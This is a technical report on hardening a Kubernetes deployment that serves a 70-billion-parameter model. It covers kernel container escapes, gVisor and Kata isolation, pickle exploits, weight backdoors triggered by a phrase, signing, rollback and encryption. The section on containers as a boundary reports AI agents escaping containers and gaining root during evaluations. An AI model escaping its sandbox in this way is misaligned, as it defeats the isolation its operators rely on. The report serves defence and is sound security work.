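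The author also recommends user namespaces for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, and claims that they keep flaws like Copy Fail inside the pod. The test supports this claim less well because it did not include Im's route through runc, which usually runs as root on a Kubernetes node even when the pod has a user namespace.

### Docker's two repairs

Patching the kernel is the proper fix for Copy Fail, but many distributions had no patch ready when the exploit became public. On unpatched machines, Docker tried to protect containers by stopping them from creating AF_ALG sockets, which its default profiles had allowed (Docker, 2026).

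Docker 29.4.2, released on 1 May, used seccomp to block AF_ALG sockets. Programs normally create a socket with the `socket` system call, which takes the socket's type as a number, so the filter could refuse AF_ALG and allow everything else. However, Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which covers many network operations and passes its arguments through a memory address that seccomp cannot follow. The filter could not tell whether a `socketcall` request was for an AF_ALG socket or an ordinary connection, so Docker blocked the call completely.

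Blocking `socketcall` broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including older ones that have no other way to open a connection. Allowing it again would have reopened the route to Copy Fail, in 64-bit containers too, because a 64-bit program can switch to 32-bit mode and make the same call.

Version 29.4.3, released on 6 May, allowed `socketcall` again and added rules against AF_ALG to AppArmor and SELinux. Their hooks run when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. Docker kept the seccomp check on `socket` as an additional layer. Im lists blocking AF_ALG with a seccomp profile as an effective defence, but Docker's experience shows that this is incomplete wherever a program can use `socketcall`.

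The LSM rules also have gaps. According to Docker's release notes, the SELinux rule requires a setting that is off by default. On a machine with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, the `socketcall` route remains open. Docker used LSM rules again in version 29.8.0, in September 2026, to stop containers from reaching virtual machines on the host through `socketcall`.

Most Kubernetes clusters run containerd or another runtime instead of Docker Engine, so this upgrade did not protect them. DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* claims that a pod with an ordinary user, no capabilities and the runtime's default seccomp profile could open an AF_ALG socket on every distribution tested, and that Restricted did not prevent it. The article is not a strong source, but Red Hat (2026) tested the flaw on OpenShift and also warned that default controls probably would not stop it.

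The example's pod has the settings that DevOps Daily describes, but it also has a custom AppArmor profile. That profile allows only TCP, UDP and one type of socket for communicating with the kernel, so it should block AF_ALG. This would stop an intruder in the model server from using Copy Fail, but not an intruder in another tenant's pod with a default profile that allows all networking.

### Read-only weights and earlier hash checks

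Copy Fail also undermines the read-only mount that protects the weights. Neither Im nor Docker tested the flaw on a model, but this follows from how it works. The server needs read access to the weights file, and on an unpatched kernel that access is enough to change the cached copy. Any other pod there that mounts the node's copy of the model, even read-only, could change it too.

At two bytes per parameter, each four-byte change affects two parameters. An attacker would need 35 billion changes to replace the whole file, but only 500,000 to alter a million parameters. A server that has already copied the weights to GPU memory would keep using the original values. A new replica on the same node would load the altered values if they were still in the cache.

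The AppArmor profile logs attempts to write to the weights, but it would record nothing here because the server never requests write access from the kernel. Investigators who later examined the disk would find the original file.

A hash check might also miss the change. Suppose the node downloads the model and confirms its digest at nine o'clock, an intruder alters the cached copy at ten, and a new replica loads that copy at eleven. The replica loads bytes that were never checked. A scan of the file in the registry or of a disk snapshot would also find nothing wrong.

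Im lists AIDE and Tripwire, two tools that monitor files for changes, among the controls that don't detect Copy Fail. This seems too broad. Such tools normally read files through the page cache, and Im explains that anyone who reads the same cached file gets the altered bytes. The tools should detect the change, but only if they run while it is in the cache. The most reliable check covers the bytes that the server has read into its own memory.

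### Are containers still a security boundary?

In 2026, the security company Depthfirst warned that "containers are no longer a security boundary." Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports the company's reasons: researchers had published 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities since the start of the year, Linux distributions were slow to deliver fixes, and AI models could quickly turn a published flaw into a working exploit.

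The number of vulnerabilities is the weakest part of this argument. Many kernel flaws affect hardware or features that a given node does not use, and others require privileges that a container lacks. Cybernews' main example, CVE-2026-72018, lets a user gain root only if they already have the capability to administer the host's network. The example model server has no capabilities, so an intruder there could not use this flaw.

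The slow delivery of fixes is a more serious problem. When Docker described its repairs on 27 May, four weeks after the disclosure of Copy Fail, Ubuntu still had no kernel patch. In August, Depthfirst disclosed CVE-2026-80521, another flaw that allows container escapes, while the latest Ubuntu release, 26.04, was still vulnerable. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes an exploit that became public before the kernel had any fix. A security company used it to gain root on current versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

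More flaws followed in October. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) describes a 13-year-old error in the kernel's code for virtual network switches. A local user with no administrative rights on the host's network can use it to gain root, and a public exploit exists. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers an error in the kernel's TCP code. Anthropic says it exploited this flaw to run commands as root on servers that use multipath TCP, which can spread one connection over several networks. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fixes when the article appeared.

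Some evidence also supports the claim about AI. According to Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*, OpenAI's agents found a published kernel flaw during an internal evaluation and used it to escape a container and gain root on the node. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped standard containers about half the time. Edera sells a competing form of isolation. The escape rate also depends on how the testers configured the containers, so it does not predict how often the models would escape a hardened pod.

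Some replies to Depthfirst's claim concern what people expect a boundary to do. A participant in the forum thread *Your Container Is Not a Sandbox* argues that Linux reliably separates well-behaved programs, but that a security boundary is needed only when one side may be malicious. The blog post *Do Containers Still Contain?* accepts that containers were always weaker than virtual machines, but argues that AI has changed the skill and time needed to write an escape.

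Hardening can also expose kernel code. iximiuz Labs, a training site for container technology, notes that user namespaces give containers access to more of the kernel. Eventus Security describes a flaw in the kernel's packet filter, CVE-2026-23111, that users can exploit only if they can create user namespaces. The server in the example is less exposed to this risk because it has no capabilities inside its user namespace and the default seccomp profile stops it from creating another.

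The evidence supports a narrower claim than Depthfirst's. Containers are still useful for separating a company's own reviewed programs, where they contain mistakes and make many attacks harder. They are not enough to separate the model from a tenant who may run hostile code, because a node will probably have at least one exploitable kernel flaw without a fix at some point during the year.

### gVisor and its limits with GPUs

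Designs that avoid a shared kernel have existed for years. An older overview by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares four of them, developed by IBM, Google, Amazon and OpenStack. Google's design, gVisor, puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program. When the model server opens a file or a connection, the Sentry handles the request, using a much smaller set of system calls to the host.

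An intruder in the server therefore has to break into the Sentry before attacking the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter limits what the Sentry can do. Im lists gVisor as an effective defence against Copy Fail, because a program inside it cannot reach the faulty encryption code on the host.

gVisor's own security record counts 28 of 28 serious kernel flaws as blocked in 2025, and 24 of 25 in 2026. The project chose the flaws itself, mainly from Google's security bulletins for its managed Kubernetes service, so the record is not an independent test. Edera also objects that the host's kernel is still shared, and that a flaw in one of the calls the Sentry makes could still lead to an escape.

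GPU access weakens gVisor's protection further. The Sentry cannot replace NVIDIA's driver, so a component called nvproxy passes the server's GPU commands to the driver on the host. It accepts only the commands it implements for each supported driver version, which blocks rarely used parts of the driver. However, malformed data inside a permitted command can still reach the driver and exploit a flaw there. gVisor also does not protect against flaws like NVIDIAScape if the toolkit still prepares the container as root on the host.

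The extra kernel mainly slows down system calls. GPU calculations do not pass through the Sentry. Suppose the example's server makes ten calls per token, produces 2,000 tokens per second, and loses two microseconds on each call. It would lose 40 milliseconds of processor time per second, or 4 percent of one of its 32 processors. These figures are assumed, and loading 140 GB of weights may slow down more, so an operator should measure both loading time and tokens per second.

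### Virtual machines for containers

Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod and runs the pod's containers inside it. Each pod therefore has its own Linux kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to separate the pod from the host. After installing Kata on the nodes, an operator selects it for a pod with the `runtimeClassName` setting.

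A virtual machine can use GPUs through passthrough, in which the host assigns whole devices to it. The NVIDIA driver runs in the guest, the system inside the virtual machine. The IOMMU, a unit in the processor, limits which memory the GPUs can access, so they cannot read another guest's data. An intruder who exploits the driver then gains control of the guest but not the host. The same applies to flaws like NVIDIAScape if the toolkit also runs in the guest.

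Virtual machines also make the read-only weights safer. If the host attaches the model as a read-only virtual disk, the hypervisor blocks writes even when an intruder controls the guest's kernel. An attacker could still use a flaw like Copy Fail to alter the guest's cached copy, but replicas in other virtual machines have separate caches. However, this means replicas on the same node can no longer share one cached copy of the 140 GB file.

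A virtual machine can start very quickly, in far less time than it takes to read the model's weights. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* quotes figures from the project behind Firecracker, a minimal program Amazon developed for running virtual machines. The project reports that a machine boots in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of additional memory.

Those figures are for small machines without GPUs. Kata normally uses a larger program such as QEMU for passthrough, and the host must reserve all of the guest's memory in advance because the GPUs may write to any part of it. Reserving 128 GiB will take much longer than 125 milliseconds. Calculations on the GPUs should run at almost full speed, but transfers between GPUs may slow down if the virtual machine cannot use the direct connections between them. A model split across four GPUs depends on these transfers,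 so operators should test them before changing the whole cluster.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Virtual machines have flaws too. In the Cybernews article on Depthfirst's warning, security engineer Ed Woodruff considers them stronger than containers because a hypervisor has less code to attack. He adds that one researcher had found four vulnerabilities in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

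In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a vulnerability in the host kernel's network code rather than in KVM or Firecracker. A virtual machine can leave part of each packet's processing to the host and attach instructions for it. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the host checked the packet's header only once, before following instructions that could change that header. It then copied too much data and sent some of the host's memory back to the virtual machine.

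iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo developed this into a complete escape with root privileges on the host. The research used an OpenAI model and cost less than $700 in API fees. However, Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a tool that removes most of its privileges and confines it with namespaces and seccomp. This is not how companies should run it in production. Amazon said that the flaw did not affect its own cloud services. Other operators have to update the host's kernel and restart the machine, because nothing inside the guest can fix the flaw.

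PwnEscape shows that a virtual machine still depends on a good deal of host software, although much less than a container does.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata with passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the server's system calls | Host's kernel | The Sentry | Guest's kernel |
| Where the NVIDIA driver runs | Host | Host, behind nvproxy | Guest |
| Host software that an intruder can still attack | Whole kernel, as far as seccomp and LSM rules allow, and the GPU driver | The Sentry, the calls it makes, and the GPU driver | Hypervisor, virtual devices and network code |
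| GPU hardware and firmware | Shared with other users of the same GPU | Shared with other users of the same GPU | Passed on to the next guest |

Firmware, the software built into the GPU, is a risk even when each tenant has a whole GPU. A tenant who altered it might affect the next tenant to use that GPU. Operators should reset GPUs between tenants and install firmware updates, although a reset may not remove a change an attacker stored permanently.

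A virtual machine protects the host from the programs inside it but does not normally protect those programs from the host. If the company runs only the model server in Kata and leaves another tenant in an ordinary container on the same node, the tenant can escape from the container, become root on the host and read the virtual machine's memory. Hardware-encrypted virtual machines are meant to stop the host from reading their memory. Without them, the company has to put every untrusted tenant in a virtual machine or reserve the node for the model.

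Reserved nodes are the simpler choice for the example, because the server already uses four large GPUs and RAND requires separation from other organisations' software at SL3 anyway. The company would still need to keep the kernel and the NVIDIA tools up to date, since an intruder who takes over the model server could use the same flaws to reach the host. Adding Kata on those nodes is most useful if the server loads adapters or code from customers.

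## Checking that the served model is the approved one

Even in a hardened container on a reserved node, the server for the 70-billion-parameter model loads whatever files are in `/models/70b`. Anyone who can write to the model store can replace those files before they reach the node. The replacements may contain code that runs when the server loads them, or only weights, some of them altered. A container limits what malicious code can do but cannot detect altered weights. To detect them, the company has to compare the files with a record of the version it approved.

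### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a library that most language models use, has long stored weights in it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, including instructions to import Python functions by name and call them with arguments from the file. A normal model file calls functions that create arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can also call `os.system`, which runs any command. It can then rebuild the weights correctly so that the server starts as usual.

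A safetensors file contains no instructions. It starts with a header that lists every array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and never calls a function chosen by the file's author. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a 2023 audit of the safetensors library by the security company Trail of Bits, which found no flaw that would let a file run code.

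According to *DITTO* (2026), people still regularly publish pickle models on platforms such as Hugging Face. PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only`, accepts only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. It makes attacks much harder, but in 2025 PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even in this mode.

Hugging Face also scans pickle files with its own and other companies' tools, as *Beyond F1* (2026) notes. *DITTO* found existing scanners inaccurate and proposes one that traces what a file would do without running the dangerous parts. On its developers' own test set, it missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless ones. Even at that low rate, if one file in a thousand were malicious, the scanner would raise about seven false alarms for every malicious file it caught. *PickleBall* instead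 enforces a policy on what a file may do while it loads.

A company that controls its own releases can avoid most of this by accepting only safetensors. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files and falls back to pickle if it finds none, so an attacker could delete the safetensors files and add a pickle file. Setting `--load-format safetensors` prevents the fallback. The operator should also leave `--trust-remote-code` off, because that option lets the server run Python files stored alongside the weights. If a model exists only as pickle, the company should convert it on an isolated machine, because converting the file requires loading it.

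If malicious code runs in the example's server, the container and network restrictions still apply to it, but it can read the weights and customers' requests and change the answers customers receive.

### Altered weights that load normally

Safetensors does not protect against someone who changes the model's weights. An attacker could retrain the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, then save it with the same array names and shapes. The altered files would be the same size as the originals and would load without errors.

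The server also makes the same system calls, opens the same files and uses the same GPUs as before. Seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux and the network policies therefore have nothing to block, and the harmful answers leave through the API like any others. Tests of the model's answers before release would miss the change unless they happened to include the attacker's phrase.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest. Changing a single weight produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. An operator can therefore detect a change by comparing digests, without knowing what the weights do.

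Digests stored next to the model detect accidental damage but not a deliberate attack, because an attacker who replaces the weights can replace the digests too. A digital signature makes this replacement detectable. The release team signs the digests with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

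*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with Google, NVIDIA and other companies.

In the example, the release process hashes each of the thirty weights files, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. It then writes every file's path and digest into one list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine correctly signed files from different versions. One digest for the whole model would also prevent this, but changing a small configuration file would then require hashing all 140 GB again. With separate digests in one signed list, the verifier can also hash several files at once.

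The list goes into a statement in the standard in-toto format. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* requires a statement to identify the items it covers, and its template gives each a name and a digest. The release process signs the statement, puts the statement and signature in one envelope, and adds the material needed for checking, such as a certificate. The result is a small separate file, so the weights do not change.

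The release team can sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign malicious models until the company revokes it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. A public log records the signature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) points out that a company that monitors the log can discover signatures it did not make.

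Before the server starts, a verifier on the node reverses these steps. It could use this command:

```sh
model_signing verify key /models/70b \
  --signature /models/70b/model.sig \
  --public_key /etc/keys/release.pub
```

The tool checks the signature on the list, hashes the files again and compares the results. In Red Hat's demonstration, verification failed after someone deleted the model's configuration file. Added files also matter, since a server might load them. NVIDIA, which uses the same format to sign instructions for AI agents, says strict verification should fail if the directory contains unsigned files. The operator can tell the tool to ignore certain paths, but verification will then miss any changes an attacker makes to those files.

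The public key must come from somewhere the attacker cannot modify, such as the verifier's own container image. A verifier that accepted any key supplied with the model would also accept an attacker's key. With Sigstore, the operator must specify the expected identity and login provider for the same reason. The company should also check the model's name, because the command above confirms only who signed the files. Without that check, an attacker could replace the 70-billion-parameter model with a weaker one signed by the same release team.

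*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends verifying a model after download and, ideally, again just before loading. It also suggests that a company's deployment policy can add rules the signature does not cover, such as a ban on pickle files.

A signature does not show that the approved model was safe. Google (2025) says signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker alters the weights before the release team signs them, every later check will pass. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which makes it harder for an insider to change the model in between.

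Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, its NIM serving software automatically checks only the files' checksums, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step for the customer. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

### Why a valid signature permits rollback

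Suppose the company releases version 1 in March and replaces it with version 2 in June, after discovering that version 1 sometimes reveals personal data from its training set. An attacker with write access to the model store can put back the version 1 files and their original signature, which is still valid. The digests, signer and model name all match, so the server loads the withdrawn version.

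Sigstore's log does not prevent a rollback to version 1, because its entry for that version is genuine. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends checking the model's version as well as its name when the signature includes the version, and treats protection against rollback as an open problem. Maruseac and colleagues listed the model version among the details they still planned to add to the format.

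Pinning the digest is more reliable. The company writes the digest of version 2's file list into the pod's specification, and the verifier rejects any file list with a different digest. If version 2 fails, an administrator has to change the specification to return to version 1, and the Kubernetes audit log records the change.

| What the attacker puts in the store | Digests stored beside the model | Signature from the release team | Digest pinned in the specification |
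|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Accepted, if the attacker also replaces the digests | Rejected | Rejected |
| An older approved version | Accepted | Accepted, unless the verifier checks the version | Rejected |
| Another model from the same team | Accepted | Accepted, unless the verifier checks the name | Rejected |

Pinning moves the risk to the specification, since anyone who can edit it can pin a different digest. The signature is still useful because it shows that the release team approved the pinned version. With both, an attacker needs a signed model and permission to change the specification.

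### Four ways to deliver a model in KServe

Whether Kubernetes can enforce a pinned digest depends on how the model reaches the node. Kliukovkin compared four ways to deliver a model in KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes.

Usually, a container called the storage initializer runs before the server and downloads the model from an object store or a platform such as Hugging Face into a temporary volume. It does this every time a pod starts, because the node keeps no copy.

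The other three paths package the model as a container image. In the "modelcar" pattern, the image runs as an extra container next to the server and shares its files. With `oci+native`, Kubernetes mounts the image directly as a read-only volume, a feature that became stable in version 1.36. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, the proposal for this feature, lists separating models from the programs that run them as one use for it. The fourth path, `oci+fetch`, is for clusters without this feature. The storage initializer downloads the image itself and extracts the files.

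Modelcar and `oci+native` name the model image in the pod's specification, where the name can include a digest. Admission control can check the signature for that digest before it accepts the pod. The container runtime then downloads the image with that digest, so the check applies to the bytes it downloads. Existing admission tools need extra configuration to find the names of images mounted as volumes.

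With object storage and `oci+fetch`, the specification contains only the address from which the storage initializer downloads the model. An admission tool could check the file at that address, but the download happens later, when the address may point to different content. Kliukovkin concludes that only a component that handles the download can close this gap.

An image name without a digest has a similar weakness, because someone can move a tag such as "1.0" to a different image. According to KServe, a node reuses its cached copy for a tag like this but downloads the image again for the tag "latest". If the "1.0" tag moves, nodes with a cached copy keep serving the old model while new nodes serve the replacement.

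### What the delivery paths cost

Kliukovkin measured three of the four paths with files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the largest of which matches the size of the example's model. Each time is the median of ten runs (five at 140 GB), measured from the pod's creation to its first prediction.

| Path | What downloads the model | Can admission control bind the name to the bytes? | First start, 140 GB | Later start on the same node, 140 GB |
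|---|---|---|---|---|
| `oci+native` | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Modelcar | Container runtime | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Object storage | Storage initializer | No | 39 minutes | 40.7 minutes |
| `oci+fetch` | Storage initializer | No | Not measured | Not measured |

Once a node had the image, `oci+native` took about the same time for 2 GB as for 140 GB, because it only had to mount files already there. At 140 GB it was 208 times faster than downloading the model again. The first start took twice as long as a plain download because the container runtime writes the compressed image to disk and then unpacks it into a second location. Object storage is therefore faster for a node that serves a model only once.

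The 208-fold difference applies only to delivery and would be much smaller for a real language model. The test files were random data and a tiny model that loads almost instantly. A real server would also have to read the 140 GB from disk, which would take about 18 minutes at the test machine's 131 MB per second. With that time added to both paths, `oci+native` would be roughly three times faster. Both the download and the reading would take far less time on a node with fast disks.

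The whole test, including the model store, ran on one machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, so it does not show what happens when many nodes download a model at once or when the store is far away. The results for object storage at 140 GB varied more than the others, probably because the storage initializer repeatedly ran out of memory until Kliukovkin raised its limit fourfold. He wrote the code for `oci+native` and `oci+fetch`, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he has published his test programs and raw data for others to check.

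The example pod mounts a volume that already contains the weights, a setup the study did not measure. Like a cached image, the volume avoids repeated downloads, but admission control cannot check its contents.

### Hashing during the download

A verifier can hash the model as it downloads or in a separate pass afterwards. In Kliukovkin's test, hashing during a 140 GB download added less than 0.1 percent to the 37-minute download. Hashing in a separate pass added 53.4 percent, or about 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading the file from disk again. For a 14 GB file, the separate pass added only 7 percent because much of the file was still in memory.

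The 0.1 percent figure depends on a slow download. The test machine received about 63 MB per second, and one processor core can hash many times that. If a node received 5 GB per second and one core hashed 1.5 GB per second, a 28-second download would take about 93 seconds. Hashing four files at once would remove most of the delay, and this is possible because the OMS list has separate digests.

Kliukovkin proposes building this check into KServe's storage initializer. The operator would specify a digest, a permitted signer or both. In "enforce" mode, the pod would not start if the model failed the check, the signature was missing or the verifier crashed. An attacker could therefore stop new servers from starting by deleting the signature, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than serving an unverified model. A "warn" mode would report the failure but start the server anyway, so it would help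 only during the transition. The proposal leaves open whether to sign encrypted models before or after encryption.

As of July 2026, KServe's developers had accepted `oci+native` but were still reviewing `oci+fetch` and the verification design. Operators should check KServe's current release notes before relying on either.

For a model on a mounted volume, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that inserts a verification container into any pod with a certain label. If the model fails verification, the server does not start. A pod without the label starts unchecked, so the cluster needs an admission rule that requires the label for every pod in the model's namespace. Sigstore describes the add-on as alpha software that supports only one verification policy per namespace. Kliukovkin adds that it cannot pin a digest, so it does not by itself prevent a rollback.

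### Between the check and the use

All these checks run before the server loads the model, and someone may change the files in between. KServe's verification would run once, when the pod starts. If the server crashed a week later and Kubernetes restarted only its container, the server would load the files again without a check. By then, another container in the same pod with write access to the volume could have changed them.

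Cached images have the same gap. The container runtime checks an image's digest when it downloads it, but normally does not rehash the unpacked files when a pod starts. The 11.7-second start therefore relies on a check that may be weeks old.

The server could close the gap itself by copying each file into its own memory, hashing that copy and sending the same bytes to the GPUs. It has to copy the file before hashing it. Loading programs often map a file into memory instead, and the kernel may then drop part of it from memory after the check and read that part from disk again.

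Linux also has features that keep checking files after the pod has started. One of them, fs-verity, protects individual files by dividing each into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashing every block. It then hashes these hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until one root hash remains. When a program reads part of the file from disk, the kernel checks the block and the hashes above it, and returns an error if they do not match the root. The example's 140 GB has about 34 million blocks, and their hashes take up about 1.1 GB.

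Once an administrator enables fs-verity on a file, not even root can write to it. But root can replace it with another file, so a trusted program has to compare the root hash with the approved value whenever the server opens the file. This comparison takes almost no time because the kernel already has the root hash. The root hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest in an OMS list, so the release process has to record both.

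dm-verity uses the same kind of hash tree for a whole read-only disk or disk image. A single root hash covers all of the model's files and their names, so an attacker cannot add, remove or swap a file without causing an error. The company has to build a new disk image for each version. This suits a model that changes every few months, particularly if a virtual machine mounts it as a separate disk. Neither feature works on an ordinary NFS share, since fs-verity needs support from the filesystem and dm-verity needs a disk.

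The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash a file when a program opens it and log the result. It can also refuse access if the file does not match its stored hash or signature. A separate monitoring system can use the log to check which version each node opened. By default, IMA hashes the entire file before the program can use it and rehashes it only after the filesystem registers a change, so it can miss changes made directly on the underlying disk. Recent kernels let IMA use fs-verity's root hash, which avoids the long initial read and adds a check on each block.

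| Method | What it checks | When it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS verification before startup | All files in the signed list | Once per pod | Changes after the check |
| fs-verity | Individual files | At each read from disk | Replacement of the whole file, unless a program compares the root hash |
| dm-verity | A whole disk image | At each read from disk | Use of a different image, unless the node verifies the root hash |
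| IMA | Files selected by the administrator | When a program opens a new or changed file | Changes made directly on the disk |

In the example, dm-verity with a signed root hash is the strongest of these options if the weights are on a local disk. OMS verification is still worthwhile when the model enters the store, because it shows who approved the version that the company uses to build the disk image.

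None of the three kernel features detects changes to data already in the page cache, such as those Copy Fail makes. An intruder who controls the kernel can also turn the features off or alter the weights in memory. Even on an intact node, they check only files, so they would not stop someone from loading a different model through the server's management interface.

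## Encrypting stored weights and managing the keys

A signature lets the company check that the 140 GB of weights are the approved ones, but it does not stop anyone from copying them. Encryption makes a copy useless to a thief who lacks the key. The model server still needs the unencrypted weights to answer requests, so the protection depends on where the weights are decrypted and who can get the key.

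### Four places to encrypt

A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data in its own controller. Once the computer has unlocked the drive, the controller decrypts everything the computer reads, so Linux receives plaintext (unencrypted data). Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, quote the aim of Opal, the common standard for such drives: to protect data once it "leaves the owner's control" and the drive has lost power. A running drive in the company's own data centre is still powered and under the owner's control, so it falls outside that aim.

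Linux can also encrypt a whole volume with dm-crypt, a part of the kernel, and LUKS, a format for storing the volume's keys. The kernel decrypts each block as it reads it and puts the plaintext in the page cache, where any program with read permission can use it. The disk holds only ciphertext, so this method also works on a network disk that someone else runs. The node needs the volume's passphrase when it starts. If the passphrase is stored on an unencrypted boot disk in the same machine, a thief who takes the machine gets both the encrypted data and the passphrase that unlocks it.

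An object store decrypts its files for every valid request, so plaintext exists in both the storage service and the node. Some services can use a key that the company controls separately. A request then fails unless its credential also allows use of that key.

The release process can instead encrypt the model file before uploading it. The file then stays encrypted in the store, on the network and on the node's disk until a program decrypts it. The model server should do this in memory, because a helper program that decrypts the file to disk would leave a plaintext copy of the weights on the node.

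| Where the company encrypts | Stolen disk | Leaked storage credential | Storage administrator | Root on the running host | Compromised model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Stops it, if the drive was locked | No | No | No | No |
| Volume | Stops it, if the key was elsewhere | No, for the copy in the object store | Only for a network disk that the node encrypts itself | No | No |
| Object store | Stops it for the store's disks, not the node's | Only if the credential cannot use the key | Only if the administrator cannot use the key or see the service's memory | No | No |
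| Model file | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No | No |

Encrypting the file covers the most cases, but drive or volume encryption is still worth having on the nodes. File encryption does not protect crash dumps or swapped-out memory, which can contain pieces of the weights or the key itself.

Tools for encrypting model files already exist. *tensorizer* (2026), a model-loading tool from the cloud company CoreWeave, can encrypt weights, and vLLM's model server can read its files, including encrypted ones, according to vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the safetensors format with encryption and access rules. Both tools leave the names, number types and shapes of the model's arrays (tensors) readable. A thief can learn the model's architecture from these, but CryptoTensors keeps them readable so that a server can find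 and load one tensor without decrypting the whole file.

### Envelope encryption for the 140 GB model

With envelope encryption, one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held in a separate service, encrypts the first. The release process starts by creating a data key of 256 random bits. It encrypts the weights with this key, then sends the key to a key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with a wrapping key and returns the result. The release process erases its unwrapped copy of the data key and uploads everything else:

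```
model-00001-of-00030.enc    encrypted weights, about 4.7 GB
...
model-00030-of-00030.enc
manifest.json               model version, file digests, segment size
manifest.sig                the release team's signature
data-key.wrapped            the encrypted data key
```

The wrapped key can sit next to the weights because it is useless without the key service. The service only has to process the 32-byte key, not the 140 GB of weights.

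When a pod starts, the model server authenticates to the key service and sends it `data-key.wrapped`. The service checks whether this server may use the wrapping key, records the request, unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection. The server then decrypts the weights in memory and copies them to the GPUs. Some services can also require proof of which software the machine is running before they release a key.

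The wrapping key may be stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a key but is designed never to reveal it. An intruder who takes over the key service's software could still use the HSM to unwrap data keys, but could not extract the wrapping key. The HSM does not protect the data key once the server receives it.

With this design, the server in the example's pod, which had no credentials or outbound connections, needs an identity that the key service accepts and a network rule that allows connections to the service's address. The AppArmor profile must also let the server read the token. An intruder in the server could use the same identity to request the data key again, so erasing the key from memory after loading helps less than it seems to. The company can raise an alarm when a key request does not coincide with a pod starting.

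The release process and the server should have different permissions. The release process only needs to wrap keys, and the server only needs to unwrap the key for its own model. Neither needs to change the permissions or delete the wrapping key. Deleting it would make every encrypted copy of the model unreadable, which is a useful way to retire an old model but would be disastrous if done by accident. If the key service goes down, running servers continue to work, but new ones cannot start.

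CoreWeave's short example saves the data key in a local file called `tensor.key`. That is fine for trying out the tool, but in production, anyone who copied the directory would have both the weights and the key.

### What changing the wrapping key achieves

Companies regularly replace, or rotate, wrapping keys. The key service unwraps the data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one. The data key itself doesn't change, so the company replaces only `data-key.wrapped` and leaves the 140 GB of ciphertext as it is. Many services skip the rewrapping, keeping the old wrapping key for existing data keys and using the new one for future models.

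File formats can make key rotation less convenient. *CryptoTensors* gives every tensor its own data key, and Qwen3-32B, one of its test models, has 707 tensors. The wrapped keys are in the file's header, which the developer signs, so rewrapping them also requires a new signature. In the example, `data-key.wrapped` is outside the signed manifest to avoid this.

Rotating the wrapping key does not protect weights whose data key has already leaked. A thief with the data key and a copy of the ciphertext can decrypt the weights without contacting the key service. The company has to create a new data key, encrypt the weights again and delete the old ciphertext from the store, the nodes and the backups. These steps don't help if the thief has already copied the ciphertext. A leaked wrapping key is nearly as bad, because the thief can use it to unwrap any wrapped data key copied earlier.

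The data key also weakens the limits on outgoing traffic, because a thief who already has the ciphertext needs to send out only the key. At 100 kbit/s, sending even the 35 GB compressed copy of the model takes 32 days, but sending the 32-byte key takes about 3 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers can safely distribute encrypted models through public hubs. This is true only while the key stays secret, so the company should restrict access to the ciphertext almost as strictly as access to the weights.

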